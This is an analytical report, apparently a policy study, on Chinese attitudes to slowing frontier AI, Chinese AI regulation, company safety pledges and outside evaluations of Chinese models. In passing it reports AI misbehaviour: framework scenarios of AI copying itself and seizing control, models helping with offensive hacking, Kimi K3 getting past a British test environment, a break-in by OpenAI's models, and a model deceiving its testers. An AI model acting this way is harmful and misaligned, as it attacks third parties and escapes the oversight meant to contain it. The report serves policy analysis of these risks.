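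Xi was also speaking to foreign guests, many from developing countries that Beijing hopes will use Chinese AI. He promised them 5,000 training places and celebrated a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. A leader who wants to look responsible to such an audience would talk about safety whether or not he was worried. The January session is better evidence of concern because it was an internal Politburo meeting, though outsiders see only summaries of what leaders say there.

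Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and wanted it to gallop like a fine horse "with both speed and stability". He did not suggest slowing down or mention general or superhuman AI, although he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American restrictions. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to stricter testing and tighter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Those measures would restrict finished products but would not stop a company from training a more capable model.

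### Beijing's reply to calls for pacing

When Amodei proposed pacing AI development in September 2026, Chinese officials mostly attacked his motives. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. He had been asked about an essay that described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy.

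A ministry spokesman does not improvise on such a subject, so Guo's answer is a reliable record of the government's public position. It shows that Beijing was not going to endorse Amodei's plan. Guo neither accepted nor rejected a mutual slowdown, and the American government had not offered one, so we cannot infer from his answer how Beijing would respond to an American offer.

State newspapers went further. *China Daily* called Amodei, Altman and Musk's support for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. It compared their proposed coordination to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. *Global Times* argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Both objected to China's exclusion, which is different from objecting to safety limits that China had helped write.

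These articles deserve less weight than a ministry's statements. *Global Times* belongs to the Party's main newspaper group, so it is unlikely to contradict the leadership on such a subject, but its editorials are not official commitments, and it often prints harsher language than diplomats use. The specialists it quotes do not make policy either. Its coverage is most useful for showing which arguments the authorities are happy for people to hear. In September, those arguments were almost entirely about containment, with little about whether the danger was real.

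Some commentators in the Chinese press assume that the United States would not cooperate either. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that no American company would actually slow down. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said that Americans always assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. If Chinese leaders think the same, they see American restraint as unlikely, which makes racing more attractive in a trust dilemma.

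Some of the Chinese objections raise the question of how the United States could win China's cooperation while restricting its chips, which Amodei's supporters need to answer. Xiang Ligang, another telecoms commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who is not a Chinese official, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also kept frontier compute from China. Beijing might respond differently to an American proposal that specified what China would get in return, although it has not promised to.

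### Advisers at the Hong Kong forum

On 2 December 2026 several senior Chinese advisers discussed the question at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. By then Altman and Amodei had both written that their companies had slowed development in recent months. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount," according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper summarising a South China Morning Post report. He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy.

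But Gao, unlike Guo, specified what he would restrict, namely systems that could go beyond the bounds of their design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted compulsory incident reporting, and cited civil aviation as an industry that keeps innovating under strict safety rules.

Advisers can be more specific than ministries because their words do not bind the government. For the same reason, Gao's remarks should not be read as an offer from Beijing. He may have been describing a discussion inside the system, or giving his own opinion as the head of a laboratory that benefits when the state puts development first. His remarks are best read as evidence that a well-connected Chinese scientist can publicly support some limits on frontier AI while rejecting a general slowdown.

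Those limits would overlap only partly with what Amodei wants. Much of the Hong Kong discussion concerned recursive self-improvement, which the panellists reportedly agreed the industry is already dealing with. Gao's rule would cover its most alarming form, an AI system that rewrites its own goals. But a company could also use AI to design a much more capable successor with the same goals, under human supervision at every stage. Gao's rule apparently would not cover that work, though Amodei's speed limit would.

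Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University and moderated the session, warned that even the top developers might be unable to predict when a model would exceed its limits, according to the Free Press Journal. If so, regulators enforcing Gao's rule would have to stop some models before anyone was sure they were dangerous. They would need a margin of safety, and a wider margin would slow more ordinary development.

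## What Chinese AI rules require and how far they reach

To enforce a limit like the one Gao Wen proposed, Chinese regulators would have to examine AI models and be able to stop some of them. They already do this before a model reaches the public, but they built this review system mainly to control what chatbots tell Chinese users. Most of what they have written about catastrophic risks is still advisory or in draft.

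### Getting a model approved

A company in Beijing that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must comply with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which several government departments issued in July 2023 and which are binding despite the word "interim". Under Article 17, providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for a security assessment and file their algorithms (Library of Congress, 2023). A chatbot that will discuss politics with anyone can clearly influence public opinion, and Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that developers must file all public-facing models before launch.

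AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market, describes two procedures, filing and registration. A company needs to file if it developed or fine-tuned the model, or runs its own copy. If it only connects an app to a model someone else has filed, it needs the lighter registration. Both processes start at the local cyberspace office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026), local offices manage registration, while filing is a national procedure. Once a product is live, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

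The tests come from Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard. But its drafters, who included staff from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, wrote it to support the filing process, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it. The main tests are:

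- **Data sources.** The company samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
- **Training data.** Staff check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent.
- **Answers.** The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must contain none of 31 listed risks.
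- **Refusals.** The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot pass simply by making the model avoid politics.

The 31 risks show what the examiners care about most. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are mainly commercial violations and harm to individuals, such as defamation. The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 for each of the other 14. Those 17 risks account for 850 of the 1,130 questions the standard assigns to particular risks, or about three-quarters.

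The list has no category for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control, though an examiner could perhaps count bomb-making instructions as promotion of terrorism. The pass mark would also be too lenient for such dangers, because a model can pass even if one in ten of its sampled answers contains a listed risk. That rate may be tolerable for insults or factual errors, but not for help with making a virus.

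Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then they had completed filings for 216 large models, more than a quarter of the national total. A company that fails the assessment cannot lawfully open its service to the public. The CAC may take down a service that launches without filing, especially one that has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The CAC's published totals count only completed filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many applications fail.

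Foreign companies go through the process too. Apple completed the filing for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, through a Shanghai subsidiary on 8 July 2026. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* adds that approval did not mean an immediate launch, and that Alibaba's Qwen model would supply some of the features.

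### What the register leaves out

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025. Regulators therefore cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. At that rate, the system is not keeping most AI products off the market.

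These figures count entries in the register, not Chinese models or AI companies. Qian explains that each entry covers a family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one even though R1 was a major advance in reasoning. The testing standard tells companies to repeat their own safety assessments after important updates, but new versions generally do not appear in the register. A developer could therefore release a much more capable model under an old entry without any change to the public record.

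The register also leaves out research and AI systems that companies use only internally and do not offer to the public. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because a company can do all of that work in-house. It might have to file the resulting model when it goes on sale, but by then the self-improvement that worries advocates of pacing would already have happened.

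The testing standard affects training only by requiring companies to filter the data before they train a model for public use. It sets no limit on how much compute they use or how capable the model becomes.

### The delays of 2023

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures. Article 6 would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. According to CNA, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while officials finished the rules, and many major products came out only after the measures took effect in August.

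This restraint was costly because Chinese companies were already behind, and every month of delay kept them from gaining users and revenue. It is good evidence that Beijing can make a whole industry wait, and that companies will hold back products to avoid trouble with regulators even before a rule takes effect.

It is weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a long slowdown. The wait was short, and the final measures were looser than the draft. The departments limited the security assessment to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A rule that also covered training would slow companies' progress as well as reduce their sales, giving them a much stronger reason to argue against it or evade it.

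### Which rules deal with catastrophic risk

The table shows the status of the main Chinese documents relevant to AI safety as of early December 2026, except for the ethics review measures, for which it describes the August 2025 draft.

| Document | Status | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Services offered to the public in China |
| Testing standard GB/T 45654, 2025 | Recommended, but used in filing | Training data and answers of public services |
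| Measures on human-like companion services, 2026 | Binding | Public services |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Binding, but general | State support for AI, ethics and risk monitoring |
| AI safety governance frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Advisory | All stages, including training |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Advisory | Development and use of agents |
| Agent-safety standard | Being drafted; meant to be mandatory | Agents; reach into internal use unknown |
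| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | Being built; advisory | Testing of generative models |
| AI ethics review measures, August 2025 | Draft | Research and development |
| General AI law | In preparation | Not yet known |
| Export curbs, October 2026 | Draft, with binding interim registration | Transfer of technology abroad |

The binding documents mostly cover AI services offered to the public, while those that might reach training or research are mostly advisory or unfinished. A Chinese regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous training run today would probably have to rely on the Party's general authority over companies, because none of the binding AI rules in the table limits how capable a model can be.

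### Loss of control in the 2024 and 2025 frameworks

TC260, the CAC's standards committee, first described loss of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The framework says that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It covers this in a single sentence, at the end of a list of "ethical risks" that begins with discrimination. The first countermeasure it lists for these risks is to filter training data and check outputs, which is much better suited to preventing biased answers than to stopping a system that copies itself.

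In the same document, they gave more practical advice about weapons. They warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They advised developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training and to trace how customers use their systems.

The 2025 version describes the scenario more specifically. CNA reports that it involves a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which a system would gather resources, copy itself and seek power. This is close to what many American researchers fear from recursive self-improvement. The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which makes the danger part of the framework's basic approach and not just the last entry in a list. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence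 Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

The framework's countermeasures also became more relevant. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix that puts human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures are sensible, but they depend on operators noticing the problem in time and on the system not having copied itself elsewhere. The framework sets no capability level at which a developer must stop training.

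For the first time, the drafters also discussed the dangers of open-weight models in some detail. They warned that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in one model could spread to the many products that developers build on it. But they proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how such flaws spread. As Sheehan and Singer point out, the government has generally supported open models, so a stricter remedy would have conflicted with its industrial policy.

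Neither framework is binding. Both have official English translations, and the first drew on a Chinese diplomatic initiative, but they are more than propaganda for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer think the 2025 framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event. The drafters' work on standards supports this view. Four months after the 2024 framework, TC260 published a draft list of standards to put it into practice, and ten days after the 2025 version, it called for help with a standard on grading AI risks.

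So the system can turn advice into technical standards quickly. But the early results include rules for labelling AI-generated content, which fit the Party's long-standing interest in controlling information. The better test will be whether measures against loss of control, such as circuit breakers, become compulsory as quickly as labels did.

### Agents and the mandatory standard

The Party's first binding rule on loss of control may come from its work on AI agents. The policy that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. CNA reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

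The document has less legal force than CNA suggests by describing these as requirements. Its title calls it "implementation opinions", a common form of government guidance in China, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level opinions that prepare the ground for regulation. It is also a plan for growth. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the three bodies want to carry out the AI+ plan and help agents develop in an orderly way. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) lists health care, finance, manufacturing and public safety among the industries where they want people to use agents.

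"Loss of control" also has a modest meaning here. In a question-and-answer session translated by Sinocism, a CAC official mentioned it alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions as a risk of giving agents more autonomy and wider permissions. A phone assistant that deletes its owner's files would count. Measures to prevent this might also help against a much more dangerous agent, because in either case developers must monitor what the agent does and cut off its access. But a developer could comply with all these measures and still train a system that its operators could not contain.

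China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike the testing standard for chatbots, it would bind developers directly. How much it reduces catastrophic risk will depend on whether it covers the agents AI companies use internally as well as those they sell. An internal agent with access to a company's code and compute could speed up AI development far more than an agent that books restaurants.

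The safety benchmark from the industry ministry (MIIT) is less promising. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts in July to help build it. The benchmark will test models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, using automated attacks and human oversight. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the CAC's testing standard. If the lists are the same, MIIT will have a better way of measuring familiar problems but no test for loss of control. The value alignment tests may not fill that gap, because in China the term could easily mean agreement with official values.

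### Rules that might reach research

MIIT's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (August 2025) comes closest to controlling what companies may develop. It proposes rules for the ethics review of AI projects. Projects on an attached list would need a second review by outside experts after passing the first, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year. The list covers research and development on systems that merge humans with machines, steer public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions.

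Ethics review could apply before a model exists, unlike the filing system. If regulators counted AI that designs its own successor as a highly autonomous system, experts could examine the project before it began. However, the listed subjects do not mention general capability or training compute, and reviewers would need enough independence to refuse a project that the state wanted. Ethics review therefore does not yet limit frontier AI, though it could become a way to do so.

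Existing rules also provide some basis for the compulsory incident reporting that Gong Ke wants. Measures that the CAC issued in September 2025 require most network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure follow separate rules. A model breaking into another company's systems would presumably count as a cybersecurity incident. TC260 issued a guide specifically for generative AI in the same month, but Mondaq's examples of serious incidents are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks. A company whose model deceived its testers without leaking anything might reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the deception.

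A general AI law could fill these gaps, but there is little sign of what it would contain. In July 2026 the NDRC said it would speed up work on the law, according to a monthly bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree. A month later Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, The Straits Times reported. A law still being researched may be years from a vote. Lawmakers did add a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. It provides for support for the technology, attention to ethics, and risk monitoring and assessment, but it is too general to define when a developer must stop.

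### The draft export curbs

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposal covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and training methods, and gives the clearest official definition so far of a Chinese frontier model. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence if its model met any one of three tests.

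| Test | Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | None; the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 |
| Ranking | Global top 10 on performance, use, safety, training efficiency or other measures | Depends on the ranking |

The compute test counts the arithmetic operations in a training run. The largest Chinese runs had reached only a fifth of the threshold, so the test would not yet cover any Chinese models. The size test counts parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It covers more Chinese models because Chinese developers often build models with a great many parameters but save compute by using only a small part of them for each task. It will soon cover others, because Alibaba announced in September that it would develop models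 with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The ranking test gives officials the most freedom. The ministries did not name a ranking organisation, and rankings often disagree. A model could qualify by being popular or cheap to train, even if it was not among the most capable. Developers can avoid the size test by building a model just below 2 trillion parameters, but they would find it harder to avoid the ranking test because officials can interpret it as they like.

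The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Some of the proposals fit that aim, including a ban on exporting AI that writes and disguises malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. But ChinaTalk's analysts place the controls on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property, and the rule's design supports that view. A company could train a model of any size, use it internally and sell it throughout China without an export licence. Controlling only transfers abroad would make little sense if officials thought such a model was too dangerous to exist.

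China's draft export controls on AI would exempt technology that is already public, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences. These provisions would help Chinese companies keep the foreign users they have gained through open models, but would do little to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. The exemption could also speed up some releases, because it gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

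The curbs are still useful evidence of what Beijing can do. Officials who can define a frontier model for export could use a similar definition in a domestic safety rule or an agreement with Washington. The compute threshold is the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and China's commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. Negotiators would therefore have some common ground on how to measure models, though they might need a lower threshold to cover any Chinese ones.

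The ministries had apparently not adopted the list by early December. Public comment closed on 15 November, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. However, a registration rule in the announcement is already binding. Since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies before they take place, and also any exports they had begun but not finished by then. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that this is not a licence requirement. Registration is meant to show officials what companies are sending abroad, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

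### What regulators punish

Chinese regulators enforce their AI rules on a large scale. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. A 2025 campaign targeted unfiled models, false rumours, pornography and impersonation. In Shanghai alone, platforms had by June 2025 removed more than 820,000 items, acted against over 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. These are the government's own figures, and removing a post or a simple agent is very different from controlling a frontier model, but companies almost certainly have to take the rules seriously given enforcement on this scale.

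Mondaq's review finds that administrative penalties across China mainly concerned content management and filing. In June 2025, Shanghai's regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app in which users chat with fictional characters, because the characters had produced vulgar material. The founder of Alien Chat, a similar service, faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI had generated. None of these cases concerned a company training too capable a model or failing to contain one.

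The enforcement record is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a company whose model was both dangerous and valuable. The developers of companion apps are much easier to punish than Alibaba or DeepSeek, because China loses little if their apps disappear. The record also does not prove that officials would ignore a dangerous model, since they can hardly punish companies for breaking limits that do not exist, and a private warning to a large developer might never become public.

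In 2026 the public security ministry inspected registered models and services across the country and found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 per cent of the companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). Over 200 services had not implemented the national cybersecurity protection scheme. Some companies' written policies differed considerably from their practice, and one leading developer left the qualifications and training of its data labellers entirely to suppliers, without oversight.

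The inspectors also found that most operators had concentrated their security resources on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and the use of data. This is unsurprising, since companies' approval depends largely on a test of their models' answers. To improve containment, regulators would probably need to test for it before release and inspect companies afterwards, instead of relying on written policies or the voluntary safety pledges that some Chinese developers have made.

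## How Chinese AI companies handle safety

China's binding rules barely address catastrophic risk, so developers largely decide how to handle it themselves. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at a Beijing law university, told an interviewer that the country's approach to frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems promptly to the authorities, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies' voluntary measures therefore give some idea of how careful they are now and how closely they would need policing under an agreement.

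### Pledges since 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the most demanding promise that Chinese developers have made. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This conditional promise to stop is much closer to pacing than anything in Chinese law.

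None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also calls compliance elsewhere patchy. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

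In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance released domestic safety commitments that largely mirrored what foreign companies had promised. The alliance belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body under the industry ministry. Seventeen companies made the commitments, including DeepSeek, according to China Daily. China's new association of AI safety organisations reissued them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign this version. Thirteen companies have also signed the alliance's commitments on AI agent safety, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

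DeepSeek apparently faced no consequences for staying out of the second round, nor did Z.ai for missing its deadline. Writing a framework is easier than holding back a model, so these failures are a bad sign for any limit that relies on companies' goodwill. A lack of Chinese expertise does not explain them, because a developer that wanted a framework could have adapted an existing one. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks, along with results from their own tests.

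A more likely explanation is that nobody in authority asked for a safety policy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written by Asia Society researchers who visited the World AI Conference that July, says that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not as a research priority of their own. If so, Chinese companies might improve quickly once regulators demanded it, but they are unlikely to restrain themselves first. Several people the researchers met also argued that American chip restrictions leave companies with less compute for safety tests. That is plausible for large experiments, but a chip shortage does not prevent companies from publishing a policy.

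Some Chinese AI companies have recently shown signs of voluntary caution. Concordia's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In October it reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department and that Moonshot was limiting Kimi's help with offensive hacking. These steps are more valuable than another pledge because they affect products, but they followed months of official alarm about cyberattacks and may partly be a response to it.

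### How Chinese and American companies compare

For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel included Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who signed the 2023 call for a pause. The experts used public material and a company survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A score of 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The table shows the overall results and those for four of the six areas.

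| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
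| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The three leading American developers are clearly ahead of the Chinese ones, but Z.ai and Alibaba finished above xAI. They did best on current harms, where both also beat Meta. This area includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarks, and is the closest of the six to what Chinese regulators already check. The institute attributes the two companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to any safety leadership by the companies. It calls leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

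All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities before release. This does not prove that Chinese developers ignore the risks of biological weapons or loss of control, because a company that tests privately and publishes nothing would get much the same grade as one that never tests. However, a foreign government deciding whether to trust these companies could not rely on tests it has not seen.

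American companies publish far more, but they have gone back on more ambitious promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. The index notes that American companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so not all of this openness is voluntary. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

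American AI companies have also broken safety pledges, so the problem does not seem peculiar to China. Companies in both countries tend to drop voluntary limits that might put them behind a rival, which is a reason for binding rules in both.

### What outside testers found

CAICT runs the most regular Chinese tests. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models designed or used for writing code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. According to AI Safety in China, the academy also concluded that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

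These findings are unflattering to China's best-known developers, but CAICT, a state body, leaves the company's name out of most of its results, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. For instance, CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. Companies also choose whether to take part. In the 2026 round, they could register for tests in June and July and receive a certificate. Anonymous results and voluntary entry probably help CAICT get developers' cooperation, but they remove most of the public pressure to fix a bad score. CAICT has also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term.

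More detailed public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it examined a model that Z.ai had released with open weights on 16 June. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and tested its safeguards in three ways:

- **Openly malicious hacking requests.** Testers put 30 requests with a clearly harmful purpose to the model. It refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards.
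- **Hacking as a technical task.** In ten longer exercises, the model had to work on exploiting software flaws, with no sign of malicious intent in the instructions. It never refused.
- **Sensitive biology.** The model answered fewer of these questions than other Chinese models, but far more than the American models, and in more detail.

Z.ai itself had published no results on safeguards. The comparison with American models is somewhat uneven, because CAISI tested those with their developers' extra filters in place, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai's online service might have blocked more. But anyone who wanted to misuse the model could download it too, so this is the right test of what Z.ai released.

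CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and it stressed the models' shortcomings in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. Its report on GLM-5.2 is harder to dismiss as propaganda because CAISI also credits Z.ai with real progress. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked the model when it worked as an agent, and the model seemed more resistant to tailored attacks than other open-weight models.

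In July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they report that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive cyber tasks they set. Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models on these tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers called their results preliminary, but they concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected businesses by itself once someone had given it access. Weak safeguards matter more as Chinese models become capable of doing more damage.

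Loss of control has received less attention than hacking. After Kimi K3 got past a British test environment in August 2026, Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to CNA. Concordia, which tracks the risks of frontier models, found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise may reflect more capable models as much as poorer safeguards, but either way safety work was not keeping up.

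### Open weights and restraint

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed. This makes Chinese models easier to examine. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission and check that the model performed as well as Z.ai had said. Open weights have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

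Once a developer releases a model's weights and people copy them, it cannot recall them, whereas a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model overnight. Users can also remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful models that anyone can download.

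A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to exercise restraint before releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights, and the British and American evaluators published their findings on 23 July. A longer gap would be a simple safety measure, and a staged release like that of GLM-5.3 could serve the same purpose. But competition discourages such delays. ChinaTalk finds evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush new models out, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often keep theirs in-house for months.

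Published models would give inspectors only limited help in checking an agreement on AI capabilities. They could measure the capabilities of those models, but a company that wanted to cheat would keep its best model to itself. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the developers had become more cautious or more secretive.

### The distillation accusations

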